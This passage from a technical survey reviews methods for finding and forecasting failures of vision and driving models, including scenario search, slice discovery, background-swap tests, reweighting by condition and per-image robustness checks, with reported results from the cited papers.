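M is the number of points the search proposed. If 80 out of 100 points fail, and each is 1,000 times more likely in the search than in use, the estimated probability of failure is 0.08%. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) builds its search on this principle, so that its failures keep a known relation to the original probabilities. An ordinary GAN like BBGAN produces points without giving q(u), so this correction can't be applied. The estimate will be too low if the search never visits some blind spots.

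Subset simulation estimates the probability without q(u) by approaching a rare failure in stages. For example, a tester might find that 10% of drives come within five metres of another car, 10% of those come within one metre, and 10% of those end in a crash. Multiplying the three gives a crash rate of 0.1%. Each stage starts from the near misses of the one before, so the method can still overlook other kinds of crashes and underestimate the rate. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of methods for testing self-driving systems, practitioners already use similar techniques but see large numbers of conditions as a major limitation.

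### Scenario search in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on driving pays more attention to where a search starts. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, point out that most methods take a recorded traffic scene and change how the other vehicles behave. In a large dataset from the self-driving car company Waymo, the recording car never moves in 20.44% of the scenes, and 30.39% begin with no other road user within 10 metres. Such scenes offer few failures to find, so Wu and colleagues train a diffusion model to generate realistic starting scenes that are more likely to become dangerous. Parashar and Fan (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, instead have a language model write scenarios based on official US crash records. They found interesting failures with only 20 simulations,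 partly because each scenario started from a real crash.

Other researchers try to run the simulator less often. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model to predict which tests will fail and runs only the 50 most promising ones. This generally uncovered more kinds of failure than competing methods. Raw failure counts can be misleading, as one experiment with a simulated small car shows. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best tests so far, had a failure rate of about 74%, but of its average 36.8 failures per run, 33.0 were exact repeats and only 3.8 were new. Ranking candidate tests by their predicted outcome gave 12.2 new failures per run.

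*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a program to ask questions that a particular vision-language model gets wrong, much like the examiner of Shu and colleagues. In *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) search over scene conditions, as *SADA* does. Their program, ISU-Test, checks whether a model can describe camera images of a car's interior, including details such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt.

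ISU-Test starts with random scenes that vary in conditions such as the driver's height, weight and expression, the position of a phone, the lighting, a child seat and any luggage. It renders each scene and asks the model a fixed list of questions about it. A correct answer adds 0.10 to the score for each of eight questions related to safety or luggage, and 0.05 for each of four less important ones, such as the driver's expression, so a perfect score is 1. A genetic algorithm then changes single conditions or combines two scenes. It favours scenes that have low scores and differ from earlier ones, replaces exact duplicates with random scenes, and rules out impossible combinations, such as a suitcase and a child in the same place.

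Sorokin and colleagues tested three general models and two BMW prototypes, and compared ISU-Test with random sampling. A run covered between 200 and about 600 scenes, depending on the model. These are the shares of scenes that counted as failures:

| Model | Any wrong answer: ISU-Test | Any wrong answer: random | Threshold 0.8: ISU-Test | Threshold 0.8: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
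| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7% | 30.0% | 14.2% | 2.3% |
| MoonDream2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's headline result, a failure rate up to ten times higher than with random sampling, is for Gemini at a threshold of 0.8. At that threshold, a scene fails only if the model makes several mistakes or at least two important ones. If any wrong answer counts as a failure, the rate is only 1.6 times higher. The search is therefore most useful for finding scenes in which the model makes several mistakes. MoonDream2, a small open model, failed so often that a search was unnecessary.

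To measure the variety of failures, Sorokin and colleagues sorted the failing pictures into groups of similar scenes and counted how many groups each method reached. Both methods reached every group for the three general models, and their coverage differed by at most about two percentage points for the BMW prototypes. ISU-Test mostly found more failures of the same kinds that random sampling found. The groups come from the failures the two methods found, so a kind of failure that both missed would not lower the coverage.

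When the models wrote a free description instead, ISU-Test reached 86% of the groups for Gemini, while random sampling reached only 24%. These results are harder to interpret because the program compares each description with a sentence made from a template. A correct description can get a low score if it uses different words or leaves out the colour of a T-shirt.

The question tests also showed which details the models got wrong. Gemini and the BMW prototypes most often misjudged which way the baby seat was facing. GPT-5-Chat most often described a happy driver as serious, which accounted for 43% of its errors with ISU-Test and 48% with random sampling. Its second most common error with both methods was the direction of the baby seat. A few hundred random scenes would therefore have been enough to identify GPT-5-Chat's two main weaknesses.

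## Finding failing conditions in existing photographs

Many testers have a large collection of photographs but no simulator or 3D models. They can't move the camera or change the weather, but they can compare the model's accuracy on different slices of the collection. A slice is a set of photographs that share a condition, such as all those taken at night. The method depends on whether anyone has recorded the conditions in each photograph.

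### Photographs with labelled conditions

Most photo collections contain few objects in unusual places, because an internet search for "ship" mainly returns ships on water. For *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) instead searched for combinations such as "bird indoors" and "car in rain". They collected about 37,000 pictures of ten kinds of object, including cars, ships, dogs and frogs. Paid workers checked the pictures and recorded the time of day, the weather and the location, and about 21,000 pictures remained in the dataset.

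Kattakinda and Feizi then divided the conditions into common and uncommon ones for each object. Rain, snowfall and fog always count as uncommon, and so does night, except apparently for frogs. A location is uncommon if few of the photographs show the object there, such as a ship on grass. They measured the effect of each condition as a gap:

G = accuracy where the condition is common − accuracy where it is uncommon

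These are the gaps, in percentage points, for four of the eight models they tested:

| Model | Time of day | Weather | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 9 | 23 | 20 |
| EfficientNet-b7 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| ViT-B/16 | 11 | 17 | 19 |
| CLIP | 0 | 17 | 15 |

All eight models became less accurate as the number of uncommon conditions in a photograph increased. When a photograph had at least one, the drop in accuracy ranged from 21.6 points for CLIP to 29.8 points for ResNet.

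"Uncommon" mostly means rare in this collection, and what is rare in it depends on the search terms. To support their choices of location, Kattakinda and Feizi measured the share of photographs that produced patterns inside a network very different from those produced by ImageNet photographs. This share was 63.5% for ships on grass and 61.8% for ships on water, so the measure barely separates the uncommon location from the common one.

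A tester can also train a program to label the conditions. Kattakinda and Feizi did this for all of ImageNet, and their program agreed with people on 74% of the times of day, 71% of the weather labels and 75% of the locations. Because about a quarter of the labels are wrong, many photographs end up in the wrong slice, which usually makes the gaps look smaller than they are.

Surroundings can also make a model report an object that isn't there. In *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, Madras and Zemel (2021) looked for both kinds of error in COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with contents that people have outlined and labeled. They call a photograph a "hard positive" if it shows an object without its usual surroundings, and a "hard negative" if it shows the surroundings without the object.

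They used two definitions of surroundings. One relies on the outlines. For an object Y and another item C, they calculate:

A(C, Y) = average of (area of C − area of Y) over the training pictures that contain Y

The area of C is zero when C is absent, so A is higher when C often appears with Y and takes up more of the picture. If A is above 0.05, C counts as a cue for Y. For example, grass is a cue for cows, and a dining table is a cue for bowls. A photograph of a cow is a hard positive if every cue for cows is missing or very small. A photograph without a cow is a hard negative if at least one of those cues is large.

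The other definition uses the five captions that come with each COCO photograph. A language model converts the captions into embeddings, and a program compares their average with the average for all training photographs that show the object. A photograph of a cow is a hard positive if its captions are unlike those of most cow photographs.

The definitions often give different results for the same photograph. A photograph of cows on a pavement is a hard positive by the outlines because there is no grass, but not by the captions, because the cows are the main subject. The reverse is true of a photograph of a giraffe with a few cows in the grass behind it.

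Madras and Zemel trained a ResNet-50 to detect each of 12 objects. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a random picture with the object gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the hard photographs, the average AUC was 0.865 with the outline definition and 0.826 with the caption definition. For bowls it was 0.749 with the outline definition and 0.642 with the caption definition, but for ties it was 0.742 and 0.822, so the definition also affects which objects look like weak points. Madras and Zemel picked the 12 objects from 171 candidates for their large gaps, so these results aren't typical of all objects. The hard photographs also aren't always rare, since by the outline definition they include 1,539 of the 2,585 test photographs that show a car.

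The choice of test also affects how well a remedy seems to work. Group DRO is a training method that focuses on whichever group of pictures the model currently handles worst. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, it raised the AUC on hard pictures from 0.691 to 0.929. On the natural photographs, it raised the average only from 0.865 to 0.911 with the outline definition and from 0.826 to 0.849 with the caption definition.

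### Removing objects and swapping backgrounds

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested how a model's answer changes when the surroundings in a photograph change, which comparing different photographs can't show. They removed one object at a time from COCO photographs, cutting along its known outline and using a neural network to fill the hole with a plausible background. They removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the picture, because larger holes are hard to fill.

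Suppose a photograph shows a desk with a computer mouse, a keyboard and a monitor. The program makes three edited copies, each with one of these objects missing. A classifier that looks for mice should give its lowest score to the copy without the mouse, so for each of the other two copies:

score(copy without another object) ≥ score(copy without the mouse)

The classifier broke this requirement in about 34% of cases across all objects. The figure was 24% when Shetty and colleagues compared the copy without the object with the average of the other copies. For mice, the failure rate was over 90% on the strict measure, although the classifier's average precision on mice was 0.88, which is good by the usual standard. In one photograph, the keyboard score was 4.67 with the keyboard removed, but only 1.99 with the keyboard present and the monitors removed.

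A model can break the requirement without giving a wrong answer, since both scores may lie on the same side of the threshold for reporting an object. The strict measure is also harder to satisfy in a crowded picture, where one low-scoring copy breaks the requirement. The editing may also leave traces, such as the shadow of the missing mouse. The 34% figure could therefore somewhat overstate the dependence on surroundings.

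Shetty and colleagues found a similar dependence in a segmentation network, which assigns a label to every pixel. Removing a car noticeably changed how well the network outlined the road in 21% of cases and the sidewalk in 22%. Most other removals had little effect on the rest of the picture, so general damage from the editing probably doesn't explain these changes.

In unedited photographs, the network also outlined roads and sidewalks less accurately when there were no cars. The overlap between the predicted and true road areas, divided by their combined area, was 0.86 in photographs with cars and 0.68 in those without. For sidewalks, it was 0.67 and 0.40. Retraining on edited pictures reduced how often removing another object affected the road prediction, from 21% of cases to 9%, but the retrained network still scored only 0.72 for roads without cars. Streets without cars may therefore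 be harder to outline for other reasons too, for example because more of them are unpaved.

Relying on an object's surroundings is sometimes reasonable. The segmentation network often relabelled a pot as a bin once the plant was gone, and a person might do the same. Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue in *Contextual Reliability* that a background is useful evidence when the object is partly hidden or ambiguous. In their driving example, a car shouldn't normally copy the speed of the car in the next lane, but if that car brakes at a crossing, there may be a pedestrian whom only its driver can see. A tester who penalises every use of surroundings would make a driving model like this worse.

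Adhikari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Context*, kept the object and replaced everything around it. They used ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. These are the accuracies of a standard ResNet50 and of a version trained only on ImageNet-9:

| Background | Standard ResNet50 | Trained on ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| From another photograph of the same class | 89.6% | 90.7% |
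| Black | 88.1% | 84.5% |
| From a random class | 83.8% | 76.2% |
| From the next class on the list | 82.1% | 72.2% |

The standard network lost 6.3 points even when the new background came from the same class, so cutting and pasting caused part of the loss. It lost another 6 to 8 points when the background was unsuitable. For the network with less training data, this further loss was 15 to 19 points, which suggests it relied much more on the background.

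Adhikari and colleagues also added fog, snow, blur, noise or coarse pixels to the background alone, and the standard network lost only 1.8 to 3.4 points. They conclude that changing the background does more harm than degrading it. This comparison depends on how strong the fog was. The object also stayed clear, whereas real fog would obscure it too.

### Slice discovery

If nobody has labelled the conditions, a slice discovery program can look for groups of similar photographs on which the model does badly. The program still needs the correct answers for the model's task. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays learned to rely on the drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. Hospital records may not mention the drain, so testers might not think to compare patients with and without one.

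Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use three steps:

1. **Embed the images.** CLIP converts each photograph into an embedding, so that photographs with similar content have similar numbers. For X-rays and brain recordings, the researchers used comparable models trained on medical data.
2. **Group the errors.** A program sorts the photographs into slices that look alike, have the same correct label and receive the same answer from the model.
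3. **Describe each group.** The program averages the embeddings in a slice and subtracts the average for its most common class. It then picks the closest of several thousand phrases. For a slice of dogs in snow, the subtraction should remove "dog" and leave "snow".

In the second step, the program chooses the slices that maximise the product of this sum over all photographs:

Σ_j P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

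Here j is a slice, z is the photograph's embedding, y is the correct label and ŷ is the model's answer. Raising γ favours slices in which the model makes the same mistake, and lowering it favours slices whose photographs look alike.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues planted blind spots in 1,235 combinations of a dataset and a model. In some, one kind of picture was rare in the training data; in others, the object to be recognised often appeared with a second object, or one group of pictures had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On natural images, its top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym for 35% to 41% of slices, depending on the type of blind spot. The right name was among its top ten phrases for 49% to 57%.

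Domino therefore missed almost two-thirds of the blind spots, so a search that finds none is weak evidence that a model has none. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security.

A much simpler method did better when the model relied on an accompanying object. It sorts photographs only by their correct label and the model's answer. If a bird detector relies on the sky, for example, many of its false alarms will be pictures of empty sky, which anyone looking through them will notice. The method is worth trying first because it takes so little effort.

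*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) begins with the descriptions instead. A language model generates descriptions of conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and a vision-language model adds others from a sample of the photographs. The vision-language model then rates from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each description. The program keeps a description if the tested model makes more errors on objects that fit it better.

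To evaluate the method, three computer vision researchers defined 21 groups of detection errors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these groups and to 21 others for segmentation. The method's precision among its ten highest-ranked results was 0.73 for detection, compared with 0.63 for the best competing method. However, Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the defined groups with the correct answer, which removed the random errors that would make the search harder in ordinary use.

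They also keep a description if the error rate rises steeply enough in any one stretch of the ratings, which may contain as few as five objects. Among many short stretches, one is likely to show a steep rise by chance. An alternative version of the check, which combines a minimum correlation, a significance test and several scales, should help.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that descriptions from an outside model may miss the real cause of an error, because that model took no part in the decision. Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which first estimate whether features such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" are present and then predict the answer from those estimates. The method changes one estimate at a time to measure how much the answer shifts, then groups the errors that involve the same misjudged features.

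This links an error directly to a feature, but most image models don't have this structure. It also doesn't explain how the model gets the features from the image. If the model wrongly detects asymmetry in a skin lesion, the cause could be a shadow, which the method can't identify unless "shadow" is on the list of features.

Konforti and colleagues report that their method finds well-known biases better than earlier methods do. Researchers often run such tests on the same few datasets. *DEXTER* (2025) describes two of them, Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men. Finding a known bias like this is probably easier than finding one that nobody has thought of.

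### Small slices and chance findings

Even a large collection may contain very few examples of a particular combination. FOCUS has four photographs of planes in falling snow and two of deer in rain. If a model gets one of the two deer right, we still know almost nothing about its accuracy on deer in rain.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain an accuracy is. With k correct answers out of n and p = k/n, the Wilson interval runs between:

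(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. If a model gets 12 of 20 photographs right, the interval runs from about 39% to 78%. With 120 of 200, it runs from about 53% to 67%. If the model's overall accuracy is 80%, its accuracy on the slice of 20 may therefore be much lower or only slightly lower.

Checking many slices can also produce false alarms. Suppose a tester divides a collection into 100 slices of 20 photographs, and the model's true accuracy is 80% in every slice. The chance that the model gets 12 or fewer right in a given slice is 3.2%, so about three slices will show an accuracy of 60% or less even though the model has no blind spot. If the slices are independent, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 96%.

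Slice discovery makes this worse because the program groups photographs partly by the model's mistakes. Low accuracy in the resulting slice is then no surprise, and an interval calculated from the same photographs is meaningless. The tester needs fresh ones:

1. Set aside part of the collection before searching for slices.
2. Write down the suspected condition precisely enough for someone else to apply it, for example "a pedestrian at night, partly hidden by a parked car".
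3. Have a person who can't see the model's answers pick out the matching photographs from the reserved part.
4. Decide what result would confirm the blind spot, and only then run the model.

The tester also needs enough fresh photographs. If the model's true accuracy is 60%, its accuracy on a second sample of 20 will be 60% or less only 58% of the time, so a tester who requires that result would dismiss many real blind spots. If the tester instead uses 100 photographs and confirms a blind spot when the model gets at most 70 right, the test would catch a true accuracy of 60% about 98% of the time and wrongly flag one of 80% only about 1% of the time.

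These calculations assume that the photographs are independent. A hundred frames from one video of the same pedestrian provide an amount of evidence closer to that of one photograph than of a hundred. If the reserved part contains too few matching photographs, the tester can search for more, take new ones according to a plan, or produce them with a generative model.

### Confounded conditions

New photographs can confirm that a model does badly on a slice, but they don't show why, because conditions often occur together. Night photographs may also be blurred, since cameras need longer exposures in the dark, or they may all come from one city.

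Suppose a detector finds 90% of pedestrians in sharp photographs and 60% in blurred ones, regardless of the time of day. If 10% of the day photographs and 50% of the night photographs are blurred, it will find 87% of pedestrians by day and 75% at night. A tester who sees this 12-point gap might collect thousands of sharp night photographs for retraining, which wouldn't help. Comparing only sharp photographs would show 90% for both day and night.

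In FOCUS, about half of the photographs with rain, snowfall or fog also show an uncommon location, compared with about a quarter of the others. Uncommon locations lowered ResNet50's accuracy by 20 points, so this overlap could account for about 5 points of the 23-point drop in its accuracy in rain, snowfall or fog.

For some objects in FOCUS, classifiers did better at night than by day. Kattakinda and Feizi suggest that bad weather could explain this, since most bad-weather photographs were taken by day and may lower daytime accuracy. But most photographs of every kind were taken by day. By the paper's counts, about 7% of the night photographs, excluding frogs, show bad weather, compared with about 5% of the rest. Over the whole dataset, bad weather should therefore lower accuracy slightly more at night. The explanation may still be right for particular objects, but checking it requires comparing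 day and night in the same weather, and only 64 photographs combine an uncommon time with bad weather.

Heat maps highlight the pixels behind a network's answer, but a highlighted background is weak evidence that the background caused an error. Kattakinda and Feizi use these maps to show a network relying on the background instead of the object. However, when Adhikari and colleagues replaced backgrounds with plain black, the maps still gave the background more than 30% of the total weight.

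The failing slice suggests a possible cause. To test it, a tester has to change the suspected condition and keep the others the same, for example by photographing the same street with the same camera settings by day and at night, or by editing a single photograph. This test matters most for repairing the model. Someone who only needs to know when to distrust the model can use the slice as a warning without knowing the cause, as long as darkness and blur continue to occur together, which would change with a new camera that takes sharp pictures at night.

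## Predicting accuracy in untested combinations and new places

A tester who knows a model's accuracy in each condition can forecast its accuracy in a place where nobody has labelled any photographs. The tester averages those accuracies, weighting each by how often its condition will occur in the new operating domain (the place and circumstances in which people will use the model).

### Reweighting by condition

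Suppose a model is right on 90% of daytime images and 60% of night images. If 80% of the test images show daytime, its average test accuracy is:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

At a site where only 30% of the images will show daytime, the forecast is:

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%

The general formula is:

forecast = Σ_c p(c) × g(c)

Here g(c) is the accuracy measured in condition c, and p(c) is the share of images at the new site that will show that condition. The tester doesn't need labelled images from the site, but needs a good estimate of p(c). If they overestimate the share of daytime images by 10 points, the forecast will be 3 points too high.

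The forecast is also less certain than the test result because it depends most on the condition with the fewest test images. With 1,000 test images, 200 of them taken at night, the 95% margin of error is about ±2 points for the test accuracy of 84% and ±5 points for the forecast of 69%.

A larger error can come from differences within a condition. Suppose the model's night accuracy is really 75% on lit streets and 45% on unlit ones. The two kinds of street are equally common in the test set, which is why the average is 60%. If 90% of the new site's night scenes are unlit, its night accuracy there is 0.1 × 75% + 0.9 × 45% = 48%, and its overall accuracy is:

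0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 48% ≈ 61%

The forecast of 69% is eight points too high because it assumes accuracy in each condition is the same at the new site as in the test set. The tester could correct this by treating lit and unlit nights as separate conditions, but would have to suspect that street lighting matters, have enough test images of both kinds, and know how common each is at the site.

*Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* uses "context shift" to mean a meaningful change in how data are generated, not just any statistical difference between two datasets. More night scenes and fewer street lamps are both context shifts, but reweighting corrects only for shifts in conditions the tester has included. The paper recommends using expert knowledge to find features on which a model systematically fails, updating benchmarks over time, and stating a model's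 limitations clearly.

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, predicted which customers of a music streaming service would cancel, based partly on how active they had been. They estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of predicted cancellations that were right) with recall (the share of actual cancellations the model predicted). When they simulated a customer base with more inactive users, the estimate from reweighting was off by 0.01, while the estimate that assumed no change in performance was off by 0.12.

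They then simulated a database fault that recorded zero activity for a random half of the users. The data again showed lower activity, but many of the seemingly inactive users were still active and unlikely to cancel. Reweighting was now off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change. When both changes happened together, reweighting was off by 0.11 and assuming no change was off by 0.06.

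These experiments used tables of customer data, so the exact errors don't apply to images, but cameras can cause the same confusion. Images may get darker because the site has more night scenes or because dirt covers the lens. If the tester uses brightness as a condition, reweighting treats a noon image taken through a dirty lens like a night image, although the model may perform very differently on the two.

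### Network Generalization Prediction

O'Brien and colleagues developed a way to choose the conditions for such a forecast, and call the task Network Generalization Prediction. They tested Faster R-CNN, an object detector, on 10,000 street photographs from Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD), a collection recorded across the continental United States. A pedestrian counted as found if the detector's confidence was above 0.5 and the overlap between its box and the true one covered more than half of their combined area. The researchers ignored false alarms, so they were forecasting recall, the share of pedestrians that the detector finds.

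There were nine possible conditions for each pedestrian: time of day, weather, scene type, image brightness, the brightness of the pedestrian's box, whether the pedestrian was on the road, and the number of pedestrians on the road, off the road and in total. Using all nine would leave most combinations untested. Even with three values each, there would be 19,683 combinations, but the test set contained only 11,653 pedestrians.

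To rank the conditions, O'Brien and colleagues calculate the mutual information between each condition C and the result L (found or missed):

I(L, C) = Σ p(ℓ, c) × log( p(ℓ, c) / (p(ℓ) p(c)) )

The sum covers every pair of a result ℓ and a value c of the condition. It is zero if knowing the condition says nothing about whether the detector will find the pedestrian, and it grows as the condition becomes more informative. The program picks the most informative condition first. In each later round, it picks the condition with the highest value of:

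I(C, L) − Σ I(C, S), summed over the conditions S already chosen

The subtraction keeps the program from choosing two conditions that give largely the same information. For example, night images are usually dark, so the time of day adds little information once the program has chosen brightness. The first six choices, which did not include weather, were image brightness, whether the pedestrian was on the road, scene type, the number of pedestrians on the road, time of day and the brightness of the pedestrian's box.

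To decide how many conditions to keep, the researchers split the test set randomly in half, measured the recall for each combination of conditions on one half and used it to forecast the recall on the other. They repeated this 50 times for each number of conditions from one to six. Three conditions gave the smallest average error, 0.63 percentage points. These were brightness (ten levels), position (on or off the road) and scene type (three types), which make 60 combinations. If a combination had no pedestrians in the test set, the researchers assumed that the detector would miss everyone in it.

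O'Brien and colleagues then used the other 70,000 BDD photographs as new operating domains. They divided the pedestrians by day or night and by small or large group, and forecast the detector's recall separately for people on and off the road. Actual recall ranged from 47% to 87%, so a single figure for all the domains would have been off by at least 20 points for at least one domain. The forecasts were within 2.5 points for pedestrians off the road and within 5 points for those on it, except for large groups at night, which appeared in only one photograph.

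All the forecasts for pedestrians on the road were too low. The test set had only 484 of them, compared with 11,169 off the road, so more of their combinations were untested and counted as complete failures. If 5% of the pedestrians at a site fall into untested combinations, and the detector would find 80% of them, the forecast will be 4 percentage points too low. For a safety test, a forecast that is too low is better than one that is too high.

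BDD was a favourable test, however. The new domains came from the same collection as the test set, and the researchers knew the exact mix of conditions because they counted the labelled pedestrians in each combination. To make the task harder, they used the recall measured on BDD to forecast the detector's recall on two collections it had not been tested on:

| | JAAD | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
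| Recorded in | North America and Europe | 50 cities across Germany |
| Number of images | 1,031 | 3,475 |
| Brightness | measured from the images | measured from the images |
| Pedestrian on the road? | labelled by hand | taken from existing labels of the road |
| Scene type | estimated from 100 images | known to be city streets |
| Forecast recall | too low | too high |

Most errors were around 10 points, and the smallest was 5, for pedestrians on the road in JAAD. O'Brien and colleagues knew the mix of conditions in the new images but used the detector's results on them only to check the forecasts. The forecasts did not account for differences in the cameras or how they were mounted. Higher image resolution alone cannot explain the errors, because both collections have larger images than BDD but their errors go in opposite directions.

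A tester therefore can't correct every forecast by subtracting 10 points. An error of 10 points can also matter a great deal for safety. If a detector is expected to find 80% of pedestrians but finds only 70%, it misses 50% more pedestrians than expected.

The new collections also came with labels showing where the pedestrians were, which the researchers needed to work out the mix. At a site without labels, a tester would have to estimate how many pedestrians walk on the road and how bright the images of them are. For JAAD, O'Brien and colleagues also assumed that brightness and scene type were independent, which would be wrong if, for example, city streets are darker than residential ones.

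### Predicting the effect of untested combinations

TestifAI, the program by Arif and colleagues, applies at most two image effects at a time and estimates a model's accuracy for larger combinations. Assuming instead that the model always fails in untested combinations is safe but can be very inaccurate.

The simplest estimate assumes that the effects act independently. Suppose a model labels 90% of images correctly after a change of scale, 80% after a change of contrast and 70% after blurring. With scale and contrast together, it should then get 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% right, and with all three effects 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4%. To check the assumption, Arif and colleagues suggest comparing the predictions for pairs of effects with the measured accuracies:

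χ² = Σ (measured − predicted)² / (predicted × (1 − predicted) / N)

N is the number of images in each test. If the sum is no larger than chance would explain, the tester can multiply the single-effect accuracies to predict the result for three effects.

This multiplication only works if the model makes almost no mistakes on unaltered images. Arif and colleagues also tested a detector on driving scenes, where its accuracy was 82.2% without any effects. If two effects were harmless, its accuracy would stay at 82.2% with either or both, but multiplying would predict 67.6% for both together. To avoid this, a tester can divide the accuracy under each effect by the accuracy on unaltered images, multiply the ratios together, and then multiply the result by the accuracy on unaltered images.

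Since effects often interact, TestifAI makes its predictions with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each sort cases by questions such as "is the blur stronger than level 2?". It trains 100 trees on the results for zero, one and two effects, then averages the trees' predictions for three or more effects.

Arif and colleagues evaluated TestifAI on handwritten digits, small photographs from CIFAR-10, driving scenes, German traffic signs and pairs of written questions. With three effects at six levels each, skipping the 125 combinations that involve all three reduces the number of model evaluations by 58%. TestifAI can also run the images in batches of 100 and end a test early when the accuracy has barely changed over the last few batches. This increased the reduction to between about 62% and 83% on the four image tasks but gave no further reduction on the text task.

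More than 90% of the estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, but that figure includes the 91 combinations on which the program had trained, where its errors should be close to zero. If all the larger errors came from the 125 untested combinations, up to 17% of those estimates could be off by more than 10 points. For CIFAR-10 and the written questions, every estimate was within 5 points, while the errors for digits and traffic signs were larger.

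The paper's headline error, below 7%, is an aggregate. In the worst task, the predicted average accuracy for the 27 combinations with all three effects at level 3 or higher was off by 10.9 points. The prediction was probably too high. A random forest averages results from its training data, so it can't predict an accuracy below the lowest one there. If three strong effects together reduce accuracy more than any pair does, the forest will overestimate accuracy.

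A few tests with three effects would reveal this problem, and Arif and colleagues recommend them when a tester suspects that the effects interact strongly. Adding such tests to the training data also made the estimates more accurate. Otherwise, starting with the simplest combinations makes good use of a limited budget, since it gave better estimates than testing the same number of random combinations. With four effects there are 1,296 combinations, and only 171 of them (13%) have at most two effects. The average error in this larger experiment was already comparable to that with three effects.

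TestifAI's overall score gives every combination the same weight, so it still doesn't forecast accuracy at a particular site. With three effects, 58% of the combinations contain all three, even if blur, poor contrast and a change of scale hardly ever occur together there. To forecast accuracy at the site, a tester has to weight the estimate for each combination by how often that combination occurs, as in the day and night example.

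Some combinations may also make the object impossible to recognise. Arif and colleagues use a measure of image realism to find these cases, but it isn't fully reliable. Two altered CIFAR-10 images received the same realism score, although a person could identify the object in only one of them.

### Forecasts for single images

A site forecast estimates how many mistakes to expect but doesn't identify which images will cause them. If a program could predict failures for each image, a car could warn its driver or a hospital could send an X-ray to a second doctor.

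One way to predict accuracy is to train a model on the conditions. O'Brien and colleagues report that Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020) trained a random forest to predict from a pedestrian's attributes whether a network would detect that person. A tester could average such predictions over many pedestrians to forecast accuracy at a site, but this would rely on the same assumption as reweighting. If the detector does badly on unlit streets and the attributes don't include street lighting, the random forest will give two pedestrians with the same attributes the same chance of detection, even if only one of them is on a lit street.

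Another way is to change the image slightly and see whether the model's prediction changes. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) make "neighbours" of a photograph by rotating it up to 30 degrees and shifting it up to three pixels in each direction. They call a photograph weak if the model labels fewer than 75% of its neighbours correctly. For the networks they trained, 42% of the CIFAR-10 test images were weak.

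For a new image without a label, nobody can say which neighbours the model gets right. The black-box version of their tool, DeepRobust-B, therefore measures only how much the answers agree. It makes 15 neighbours, has the model label them, and calculates:

λ = Σ p_i²

Here p_i is the share of answers that name class i. If all the answers are the same, λ is 1. If two out of five are "cat" and three are "dog", λ is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If two out of five are "cat", two are "dog" and one is "bird", λ is 0.36. An image counts as weak if λ is below a threshold set with labelled images.

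The average F1 score for identifying weak images was 96.5%. It fell to 72.9% under a stricter definition, which counts an image as weak only if the model gets fewer than half of its neighbours right. A white-box version uses the values in the network's second-to-last layer instead of generating neighbours, and its average scores were lower, at 76.9% and 61.1%. Zhong and colleagues also applied this version to networks that steer a simulated car in rain and fog, where its best score was 78.9%.

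The researchers also tried flagging every image with a confidence below a fixed value. For one network on CIFAR-10, this flagged 1,424 images, of which 1,218 were weak, but there were about 5,000 weak images in total. DeepRobust-B flagged 4,971 images, of which 4,714 were weak. A higher confidence threshold would have caught more weak images, so the comparison understates how well confidence can work. But many images that the network labelled correctly and confidently were weak, and a low threshold misses these.

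A model may label a weak image correctly and fail only after a small rotation. It is more dangerous when a model gives the same wrong answer for an image and all its neighbours, because λ is then 1 and DeepRobust-B marks the image as safe. This was probably rare in the experiments, where agreement and accuracy were closely related, but it could happen more often with a kind of object or viewpoint that the model has never seen.

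*Cumulative Consensus Score* (Manoharan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to object detectors. It alters each image in several ways and measures how well the detector's boxes overlap across these versions. In controlled tests on two datasets, the score showed over 90% "congruence" with measures that require labels. The score has the same limitation, because a detector may overlook the same pedestrian in every version of an image.

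### Estimating accuracy from confidence

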